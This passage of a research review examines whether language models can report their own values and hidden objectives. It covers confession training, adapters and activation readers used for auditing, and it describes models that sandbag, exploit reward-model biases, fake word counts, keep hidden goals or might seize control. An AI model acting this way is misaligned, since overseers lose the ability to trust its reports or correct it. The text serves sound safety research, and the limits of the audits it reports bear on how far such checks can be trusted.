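Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected, because training a model to choose low ceilings may also have taught it to say that it prefers them. They think Betley and colleagues' results could also reflect either introspection or this effect of training. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, classifies the self-reports in Plunkett and colleagues' work, and in Binder and colleagues', as reports about behaviour rather than internal states.

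### Whether the report and the behaviour share a cause

A man might correctly say that he gets irritable when he is hungry, but only because his wife told him. If his temper improved, he might go on saying it. A model's accurate self-report could also become false when its behaviour changes if the report doesn't come from whatever produces that behaviour, so a developer would like to know where the report comes from.

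Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for a shared cause by repeating the Macbeth experiment with open models, whose internals they could study. They trained adapters, which are small sets of weights added to an otherwise fixed network. In the largest model, Qwen3-32B, accurate reports appeared well after the behaviour they described. After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. By step 3,000 these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, though nobody had trained the model to report anything.

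So for part of its training, the model had preferences it could not describe. A developer who questioned a model at that stage could be misled about a habit it had just acquired. The gap was much smaller in a single run where the model could reason in writing before it answered. Smaller Qwen models never learned to report their preferences accurately, although they chose almost as well. Two of them had negative correlations, so they tended to describe the opposite of what they did.

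To find out what had changed, Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of adapters, each pair on the choices of a single new character. They built one adapter of each pair on the early version of the model and the other on the late version. Both made good choices, but only the one built on the late version gave accurate reports. The researchers estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to the choices and how much to the reports, then compared the two patterns. On a scale where identical patterns score 1 and unrelated ones 0, the adapters that gave accurate reports averaged 0.34 and the others 0.08.

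They also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. Models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can report a preference once it stores the preference in layers early enough that its existing machinery for describing things can use it. In line with this, a 14-billion-weight model gave much better reports when they trained only the first 10 to 20 of its 40 layers.

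The method compares patterns of computation, so people can use it without understanding the report or knowing whether it is true. But it isn't yet reliable for judging an individual model, because the two groups' scores overlapped. Some accurate reporters scored low, perhaps because they were right for the wrong reasons. The preferences were also very simple, with five numbers added together, and nobody knows whether the method would work for something like loyalty to a user.

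### Misaligned models that rate themselves

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) studied models made dangerous by emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model harmful much more broadly. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code, then tried to repair the models by training them on correct answers or secure code.

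At each stage they measured the models' harmfulness with 320 provocative prompts, scoring each prompt by the worst of ten replies. They also asked the models to rate themselves on six traits, such as good or evil and honest or dishonest, without showing them examples of their own behaviour. The table gives averages over the three model sizes, on scales from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). The first row combines all six traits, and the second uses only the harmless-or-harmful question.

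| | Before training | Wrong trivia | Trivia, after repair | Insecure code | Code, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating, six traits | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Self-rating, harmfulness only | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Measured harmfulness | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.24 |

The models rated themselves more harmful after they became harmful, and less harmful after the repair. Across 15 models, self-rated and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that developers could use such self-ratings as a warning signal alongside tests of behaviour, but add that a deceptive model might lie.

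The signal is less reliable for individual models. Of the three models trained on insecure code, the middle-sized one was the most harmful, with a measured score of 0.56, but it rated itself the least harmful, at 0.24. The repaired trivia models are more worrying because their self-rated harmfulness fell by more than three quarters, while their measured harmfulness fell by only about 40 percent. The largest model was nearly back to normal, but the two smaller models still averaged about 0.55 and rated their own harmfulness at only 0.26 and 0.17. A developer who asked the two smaller models whether the repair had worked would have got a much too optimistic answer.

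This may simply be because training on wrong trivia answers teaches a model to give wrong answers. If a model has learned to think of itself as helpful, the wrong answer to "Are you helpful or unhelpful?" is "unhelpful". Training on correct answers would then restore the good self-rating whether or not the model still behaved badly. This can't easily explain why models trained on insecure code also rated themselves as worse, though their ratings changed less. Vaugrante and colleagues accept that the models may have learned to describe themselves as misaligned without introspecting.

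### An AI that does not know it is misaligned

These models had already become harmful when the researchers questioned them. But an unknowingly misaligned AI, one whose overseers can predict its bad behaviour better than it can, may never have behaved badly. For example, an assistant might behave well while humans supervise AI safety research, but try to take control once it believes they have handed that research over to AIs. The assistant may not know that it would do this, but testers could find out by faking the handover.

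An AI could fail to know how it would act in a crucial situation because it never thinks of the situation, or because it can't tell without being in it. No amount of computing power removes the second limit for every agent. Some experience might also change the AI's dispositions, making even an accurate earlier forecast out of date.

The 4.5 percent guess in the blog post that defines the term is the product of separate chances for poor introspection, poor reflection and successful human research. Multiplying is correct only if each figure already assumes that the earlier conditions hold. An AI that is bad at introspection is probably also worse than average at reflection. If poor introspection raised the chance of poor reflection from 30 to 60 percent, the result would double to 9 percent. The definition also leaves out cases where the humans are as ignorant as the AI. These cases could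 be more common and are no safer.

An AI that hasn't discovered its real goals can't plot to achieve them, but it could still do damage, for example by cheating on its tasks. It might also seek power because it is unsure what it will want. The post compares this to someone who freezes her eggs because she may want children later. Computing resources and freedom from oversight would be useful for almost any goal, so an AI that suspected it might one day have unusual goals would have a reason to acquire both early.

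An AI might learn about its own dispositions from its first bad act. However, one copy of a model may never learn what another copy did, and an AI that noticed it had cheated on a programming test might reasonably regard this as only weak evidence that it would ever try to seize power.

An AI with so little self-knowledge could still be dangerous. People with poor insight into their own motives can be excellent strategists, and an AI might likewise be good at hacking or persuasion but bad at introspection. Overseers might find it easier to catch an AI that doesn't know it is misaligned, because it has less reason to hide what it does, but they couldn't find the problem by questioning it.

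### Finding out by thinking about it

A contrary argument is that capable AIs will discover their own misalignment, because the skills that make them useful also lead them to examine their goals. Suppose a company asks an AI to reduce complaints about late deliveries. To do this well over several weeks, the AI has to ask what the company really wants, since it could also reduce complaints by making the complaint form harder to find. It therefore learns to look for the purpose behind an instruction. Eventually it may ask why it follows the company's instructions at all, and the answer to that is only implicit in its weights.

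Reasoning of this kind also leads the AI to consider cases that its developers may never have trained it on. Someone asked for five dollars in the street might wonder what she would do if a hundred more people asked. An AI could similarly ask how its principles would apply if it ran the company, or the world. In such cases, its principles might lead to conclusions that nobody intended. If it has long-term memory, it could keep those conclusions and act on them later.

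Whether this happens depends partly on training. Developers could reward an AI for returning to its task whenever its thoughts wander to its own goals, and keep reminding it of the user's instructions. According to the argument, though, these measures have to work every time, over millions of long chains of thought, because a single lasting conclusion may be enough to cause trouble.

Reasoning about a goal also doesn't necessarily change it. A person can understand exactly why she gets thirsty, and wish she didn't, without becoming less thirsty. Training may have made following instructions as basic to an AI as thirst is to us. But people can reason their way into acting against a basic drive, as hunger strikers do, sometimes until they die.

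There is little evidence either way. The closest experiment, from 2024, tested whether models of GPT-4's generation would sensibly move from a subgoal back to the larger goal it served, but not whether they would question the larger goal. People have reported models whose apparent goals changed over very long conversations, but these reports are anecdotal.

Both arguments may be right, but about different times. An AI could not know its goals when its developers question it before release, then work them out on its own weeks into a long project. The developers would still have its sincere denial on file and might not think to ask again.

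If reflection changes the AI's goals, though, "discover" is the wrong word. An AI that decides, after long thought, that it has no reason to obey its users may have discovered a goal it already had or formed a new one. If it formed a new one, it was not mistaken about its goals when it said earlier that it wanted to help them.

### Whether there is anything settled to know

In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), the psychologist Nick Chater argues that people have no stable beliefs and desires to discover, and that the brain makes them up from moment to moment, drawing on memories of what we thought and did before. If he is right, someone in a choice-blindness experiment who praises the face she has just rejected isn't misreporting a stored preference, because she never had one.

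In the study of people choosing homes, the participants' preferences were consistent from one choice to the next, which counts against the strongest form of this view. Chater could reply that the participants were following precedents set by their own earlier choices. But a developer might be satisfied with an AI that chose this consistently, whether or not its choices came from any deeper values.

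For language models there is another reason to doubt that a question about values has a single answer. Plunkett and colleagues trained one network to have the preferences of 100 characters, including Macbeth and Thor. The assistant that users talk to may be one more character, though one that training has reinforced much more. On this view, goals belong to the characters rather than to the weights as a whole. Vaugrante and colleagues mention a similar hypothesis about emergent misalignment, that narrow training brings out a broadly evil persona.

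An assistant's report could then be sincere and true of the character that gives it, yet provide no information about another character that the same network might adopt after a long conversation or an unusual prompt. Unknowing misalignment would also be more plausible, because it would require only that one character cannot foresee what another would do, rather than that a single coherent agent is mistaken about itself.

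Even so, if the network's weights and settings stay fixed, there is a definite probability that it will lie in reply to a particular message, whichever character is speaking. The question "Would you hide a failed test if your manager was about to cancel the project?" therefore has a right answer, which a developer can check by staging the situation. But "What do you ultimately value?" may have no answer until the model makes one up, and it might make up a different one if she worded the question differently.

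## Training models to report on themselves, and checking the reports

According to premise 4 of the objection, AI systems know too little about themselves for the proposals that rely on their self-knowledge to work. The proposals may still work if developers can train models to report on themselves more accurately, or can catch false reports. Researchers have been working on both, mostly since late 2025.

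The right remedy for a false report depends on whether the model lacks self-knowledge or is being dishonest. A coding assistant might edit a file its user had told it to leave alone, then say it followed all her instructions. It may not have noticed the edit, in which case rewarding it for admitting violations won't help. If it is hiding the edit, better self-knowledge won't help and might even make it better at hiding things.

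The report is worded the same way in these cases, so the user can't use it to tell them apart. She might learn more by changing the incentives. If the assistant reports the edit as soon as doing so is no longer penalized, it probably had the information all along.

### A second answer rewarded only for honesty

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a training method that removes the cost of admitting things. It works like this:

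1. The model answers the user and gets a reward that depends on many things, such as correctness, style and safety.
2. A system message asks for a confession. The model lists every instruction its answer should have satisfied, including implicit ones, says whether it satisfied each, and notes any doubts or judgement calls.
3. A separate reward model, a program that scores outputs during training, scores the confession for honesty alone.
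4. The confession's score never affects the reward for the answer.

In a passage quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an "anonymous tip line" where the model can turn itself in. Unlike a real criminal, the model is rewarded for doing so and keeps what it gained from the offence.

In one example, a user asked GPT-5 Thinking for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model noted in its reasoning that exact counts would be hard, then wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whether or not the number was right. It admitted in its confession that the counts were wrong.

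OpenAI reports that false negatives, cases in which the model broke an instruction and failed to confess, averaged 4.4 percent across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. This is a share of all cases, including those where the model did nothing wrong. Dividing it by the share of cases that contained a violation gives the share of violations that the confessions missed. The table does this for four invented violation rates, assuming that the model never confesses to something it didn't do.

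| Cases with a violation | Violations missed | Chance of a violation when the model confesses nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.5% | 18% |
| 50% | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 44% | 4.7% |
| 5% | 88% | 4.4% |

If the model breaks an instruction in half of all cases, its confessions catch more than nine violations in ten, and a clean confession, one that reports no violation, lowers the chance of a violation from 50 to about 8 percent. If the model breaks an instruction in only 5 percent of cases, the same 4.4 percent figure means that it hides or overlooks nearly nine violations in ten, and a clean confession barely lowers the chance of a violation. OpenAI's tests were meant to produce violations, so they probably belong near the top of the table. But the 4.4 percent can't be applied to ordinary use, where violations are presumably rarer.

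An average can also hide one very bad result. Nine tests at 1 percent and a tenth at 35 percent would also average 4.4 percent.

Almost all the misses happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake, and a reward for honesty can't do much about that kind of ignorance. It isn't clear how much dishonesty there was to remove, because GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before this training, and the tests gave it reason to misbehave but little reason to lie about it afterwards. The training may mainly have taught it to check its work more thoroughly. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show that the method works on a model determined to conceal something.

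In another experiment, which tested candour more directly, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge, which the model could fool, to score both the answers and the confessions. During training, the model learned to trick the judge with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly every violation. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth and pointing to the evidence is usually easier than inventing a story that will convince a judge.

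This seems right for word counts, which the judge can check against the text, but it is less convincing for violations that leave no trace. If a purchasing assistant favoured one supplier for a bad reason, it could write "I compared all the suppliers fairly" as easily as the truth, and the judge couldn't tell the difference. As models get better at predicting which lies will go undetected, more of their violations may fall into this category.

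Developers could also make confessions less reliable by using them to train away bad behaviour. The ML Safety Newsletter warns that this selects for models that behave badly and lie about it, as well as for models that behave well and are honest. The researchers tried to avoid this problem by training GPT-5 to confess on a quarter of the examples and training its abilities on the rest.

### From wrong answers to hidden objectives

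Confessions cover what a model did, but a developer also wants to know what the model is trying to do, and a model with a secret goal has a reason to lie about it. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) tested whether a model that learns to admit small errors will also admit to a hidden objective.

Researchers wrote 385 school-level questions and used each one in two short conversations to train GPT-4.1. The model answered correctly in one and incorrectly in the other. In both, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly. None of the 770 conversations mentioned secrets or objectives.

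The researchers then gave the model long tasks, each with a hidden objective that the instructions told it to keep confidential. For example, it had to arrange travel for a conference but book only American Airlines, even though those flights cost far more. In another task, it planned a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outside email address. Afterwards they asked it whether it had a hidden objective.

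They scored the answers with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is the share of hidden objectives that the model admits, and precision is the share of its admissions that are true. The original GPT-4.1 denied every hidden objective and scored 0. After the training, it scored 0.98 and falsely admitted to a hidden objective in at most 1 percent of cases. It revealed 28 to 100 percent of the details, depending on the task. In three of the four tasks, giving it an innocent decoy objective to mention instead made no difference.

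In a further experiment, Li and colleagues collected very hard questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer, which suggests that it believed that answer. Training the model to say that these answers were false, as they were, mostly returned it to hiding its objectives, while training it to say that they were true, as it apparently believed, restored much of the improvement. The improvement therefore seems to depend on rewarding the model for saying what it thinks, even when it is mistaken.

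So the method addresses a lack of candour but not ignorance, and a model that is sincerely wrong about its goals will remain wrong. Li and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their method, since a model might learn to pursue an objective from examples without being able to put it into words.

The hidden objectives in these tests were also written in the model's instructions, so it only had to repeat what it had read, which takes no introspection. In a variation, the original GPT-4.1 did the tasks and the trained version answered questions about the transcripts. The trained version revealed fewer details and was more easily misled by decoys, but still did far better than the original.

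The effect may come partly from weaker obedience, because confessing meant breaking an instruction to keep quiet. When developer and user instructions conflicted, the trained model followed the developer 61 percent of the time, down from 72 percent before training. Li and colleagues doubt that weaker obedience is the main explanation. The training did nothing to stop the model from pursuing its hidden objectives.

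### Planting behaviours in order to report them

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, worked with behaviours that come from training and appear nowhere in the instructions. They needed many examples of models giving true descriptions of themselves, so they made the models to fit the descriptions:

1. They took one starting model, Llama 3.3 70B, and trained hundreds of copies, each with a behaviour of its own. One kept bringing up tidal pools. Another added mistakes when a user asked it to fix spelling.
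2. They wrote a first-person description of each behaviour, such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead".
3. They trained a single adapter, which they attached to the copies in turn. With the adapter attached, each copy had to give its own description when asked about its behaviour.
4. They attached the adapter to copies they had held back, scored its reports, and trained it further by direct preference optimisation to favour accurate reports over invented ones.
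5. They attached the finished adapter to new models, built from the same starting model, and questioned them.

The adapter can't succeed by memorising an answer, because the question and the adapter are the same for every copy. The difference between the reports has to come from the copies' own weights.

Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to deny their hidden behaviours, such as covertly promoting a country's interests. An AI investigator chatted with each model, using one auditing tool at a time, and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 59 percent of runs with the adapter, 53 percent with the next-best tool, and 44 percent with the best tool that reads a model's internals.

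The investigator failed in about two out of five runs, even with a generous allowance of ten guesses. But the adapter had not been trained on models like these, and it correctly described 50 of the 56 at least some of the time.

The adapter also worked on models with the kind of behavior that deliberate tampering could produce. Nine models answered harmful requests sent in a cipher but otherwise behaved normally. For seven of them, at least one of five attempts produced a report that the model would comply with harmful requests, although none of the reports mentioned the cipher.

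The result most relevant to values concerns a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models. Its developers had given it dozens of odd habits, all serving the single hidden goal of getting high scores. The adapter raised the number of these behaviours that the model reported from 2 of 52 to 16, including one that nobody had trained into it directly. But the model's answers to 100 questions never mentioned the goal of getting high scores. An overseer relying on these reports could have trained away all 16 habits while leaving the goal intact. The adapter had been trained on models with only one behaviour to report, which may be why the reports didn't connect the habits to a common goal.

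### How much of this is self-knowledge

Shenoy and colleagues got part of the effect with much less than a full adapter. On a smaller model, adding one fixed list of numbers to the activations at a single layer made correct reports 2.4 times as common. The same list can't contain information about every copy's behaviour, so that information must already have been in the copies, and the change must have helped it reach their answers.

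Smaller copies not trained to keep secrets still described their behaviour correctly less than 10 percent of the time without an adapter. The networks contained the relevant information but rarely used it to answer the question, so neither ignorance nor concealment explains the failure very well. For these models, the adapter seems to improve access to that information, while for the AuditBench models it also has to overcome training to deny their behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that the result is introspection in Binder and colleagues' sense.

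False reports are the method's main weakness. When a model has none of the behaviours the adapter has learned about, the adapter tends to invent one of them. Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter on two models that sandbag (deliberately perform below their ability), which ten earlier methods had failed to identify reliably. With the adapter, these models described themselves as sandbagging in 33.0 percent of replies, compared with 15.8 percent for similar models that weren't sandbagging. A single admission therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is sandbagging. Many replies from the same model would be stronger evidence, though only if the auditor knew the usual rate of false admissions for models of that kind.

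The problem is worst for the starting model itself. To test whether an adapter could report a behaviour that was there from the beginning, the researchers repeated the whole procedure with each of two AuditBench models as the starting model. One gave glowing feedback to Anthropic's researchers but not to other people, and the other faked solutions to impossible programming problems.

When such a behaviour was added later, the adapter revealed it in 22 and 26 percent of replies. When it was already in the starting model, the rates fell to 8 and 10 percent. Without an adapter, the rate was 0 percent. But a developer who wants to know whether her main model is misaligned is asking about the starting model, so she would get the lower rates and more invented reports.

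### Reading a model's activations from outside

A developer can also have a second model read the first one's activations. One such model is the activation oracle, which is unrelated to the reflective oracles of theory. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train a copy of a model to answer questions about activations taken from the original. The researcher inserts the activations at marked places in the copy's prompt and asks, for example, what the original is planning. They found that their oracles matched or beat the best existing interpretability methods on auditing tests.

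Using a separate oracle to read a model's activations mainly addresses concealment, because the oracle has no obvious incentive to hide what the model is doing. It can also help when the model lacks self-knowledge, if the activations contain information that never reaches the model's answers. But an oracle that finds no sign of deception doesn't prove that the model is honest, because the oracle may be unable to describe what the activations contain. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between what an activation contains and what an oracle can put into words, and studies oracles that have developed blind spots for particular concepts.

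The wording of a question can also bias the answer. To limit this, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or deployment, then repeats the question with the options swapped, in case the oracle tends to choose the last one mentioned.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do without questions. Their tool consists of two models. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation *h* into a short text. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the text and produces a guess *ĥ* at the original activation. Training reduces the average size of the error,

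|*h* − *ĥ*|²

so the verbaliser earns its reward by writing descriptions from which the reconstructor can work backwards. Nobody has to know in advance what the activation means. On a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect, the finished tools reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This provides some check on each description, because a text that missed everything important would lead to a poor reconstruction. The two models might still have developed a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

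But the check applies to the description as a whole, and individual sentences can still be false. Given a text about Korean historical records, the tool might name a source that the text never mentioned. During training, the reconstructions improved while the rate of false claims stayed about the same. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust general themes more than details, and give more weight to a claim that recurs at several nearby points in the text.

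They also tested descriptions by editing them. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the tool's description suggested the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model changed its rhyme as intended about half the time.

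In another case, Opus 4.6 saw a formula that rewarded even numbers, and a user asked it for an odd one. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised, and altered the activations to match, it gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't mention giving an odd number, so this is good evidence that the description had captured a cause of the behaviour. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it on the public version of the model.

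These tools may also find goals that self-reports miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI investigator use one on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the same hidden goal as the model that had admitted to 16 habits. In successful runs, the investigator got the model to show a habit, such as putting chocolate in a recipe, and the tool produced a description of the habit as a known bias of reward models. The investigator didn't need access to the training data. The two studies used different models and used their tools for different tasks, so this doesn't show that reading activations is better in general. The result also depended on which layer the tool read, and descriptions from a later layer didn't include reward models.

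This method also falls somewhere between an outside reading and a self-report. The verbaliser began as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had the same knowledge of reward models in its weights and may have drawn on that as well as reading the activations. If a model can't express something it contains, such as the trigger for a secret behaviour, a reader built from the same model might not be able to either.

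### When nobody planted the answer

In most of these experiments, researchers knew what a correct report would say because they had put the behaviour or objective into the model themselves. They don't have this knowledge about values that a model acquires in ordinary training.

Even planted behaviours are an uncertain guide, because the label describes what the researchers tried to teach, and the model may have learned something else. A copy trained to play down fire risks might have learned to give bad safety advice of every kind. If it reported this, it would be right, but a grader might mark it wrong. In Shenoy and colleagues' study, some copies labelled as having rare habits never showed them in testing. Leaving these copies out made little difference to the results, so the adapter's training seems to tolerate some false labels.

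Without labels, the best that researchers can do is to make predictions and test them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for the belief that one is being tested, which is as hard to observe directly as a value. They reasoned that three changes should make the belief stronger or weaker, and looked at whether the tool's descriptions changed to match:

- They compared test conversations with real ones. The descriptions mentioned testing more often in the test conversations.
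- They pushed the model's activations towards or away from the pattern associated with being tested. The mentions rose and fell accordingly.
- They rewrote test questions to sound more like messages from real users. The mentions became less frequent or stayed the same.

The descriptions suggested awareness of being tested in more than 5 percent of conversations for 10 of 16 tests, and in 7 of those 10 the model's output never mentioned it. Agreement on all three counts is good evidence that the tool measures something real, but it doesn't show how strong the belief is. If the tool detects awareness in 20 percent of conversations, that doesn't necessarily mean the model believed it was being tested in 20 percent of them. In one test, where the model could blackmail an engineer, the tool detected awareness less often than the model's output mentioned it.

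A similar check might work for values. If an assistant accurately reports that it cares about honesty for its own sake, it should be as honest when nobody can check as when somebody can. The developer could stage both situations and compare the assistant's behavior. However, the assistant may notice that the supposedly unchecked situation is staged and realize that it is being checked. With tools that detect this belief, the developer could identify which results to distrust.

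Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, recommend four checks on a self-report. Suppose an assistant says that it refused a request because it was worried about the user's safety:

1. If researchers suppress the activity that represents the user's safety, the assistant should become less likely to refuse.
2. Other ways of reading the network should also find that it considered safety.
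3. The assistant should give the same explanation when the question is worded differently.
4. When it is more confident in such explanations, they should turn out to be right more often.

The third check is the easiest and probably the weakest. Claude 3.5 Haiku could say in many different ways that it adds by the schoolbook method and be wrong every time. The fourth requires some reports whose truth is already known, so for values it runs into the original problem again. The first is the most informative because it tests a cause. It works well for a single refusal, but nobody knows which activations correspond to caring about honesty in general, or whether any do.

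Barez and colleagues conclude that self-reports can suggest what to investigate but cannot establish that a model has no hidden objective. The evidence supports this. If a model reports, unprompted, that it fakes its test results, someone can check the tests, but a report that it has no secret goals gives them nothing specific to check.

### Learning what a good report sounds like

Training a model on its reports about itself rewards whatever the grader accepts. If the grader has the correct answers, the model can score well only by being accurate. Otherwise, the model can also score well with reports that are merely plausible, and the developer may not notice which kind it has learned to give.

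There are signs that the adapter's reports already depend partly on what the models in its training were usually like, as well as on what it finds in the model it is examining. When Shenoy and colleagues included a hundred well-behaved copies in its training, such as a medical expert who put safety first, the adapter became worse at exposing bad behaviour. On one group of misaligned models, correct reports fell from 40.5 to 25.6 percent. The researchers think that seeing so many harmless models taught the adapter to expect harmlessness. The reports it invented about normal models are further evidence, since they describe behaviours that were common in training.

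A developer who wanted to train a model to report its values would face a worse version of this problem, because she doesn't know the right answers. She might write the ones she hopes are true, such as "I care about being honest with users". The model would learn to say this convincingly even if it were false, and it would pass the same test afterwards either way. The experiment with hard questions suggests another problem, because rewarding a model for statements it didn't believe removed most of its willingness to admit hidden objectives.

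She could instead train it only on reports that she can check, such as predictions of its behaviour in situations she can stage, and hope that the accuracy carries over to questions about values, though it is hard to know how far it will. With a model of 14 billion weights, Shenoy and colleagues' adapters gave correct reports up to 64.4 percent of the time on new behaviours of the kinds used in training. On AuditBench, whose models were trained with different methods, they never got much above 10 percent, and adding more kinds of behaviour eventually stopped helping. The larger Llama model did considerably better. Accuracy may drop even more between planted behaviours and values that nobody planted, and nobody can measure that drop without already knowing the values.

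As with a model's inspections of its own weights, a developer could keep some of the checks out of training. For example, she might use one judge to reward confessions and use the activation readers only for occasional audits. If the confessions started to sound better while the readings stayed the same, she would have reason to suspect the model was learning to score well with the judge. If a confession and a reading disagreed about a case, at least one would be wrong, and she could stage that situation next.
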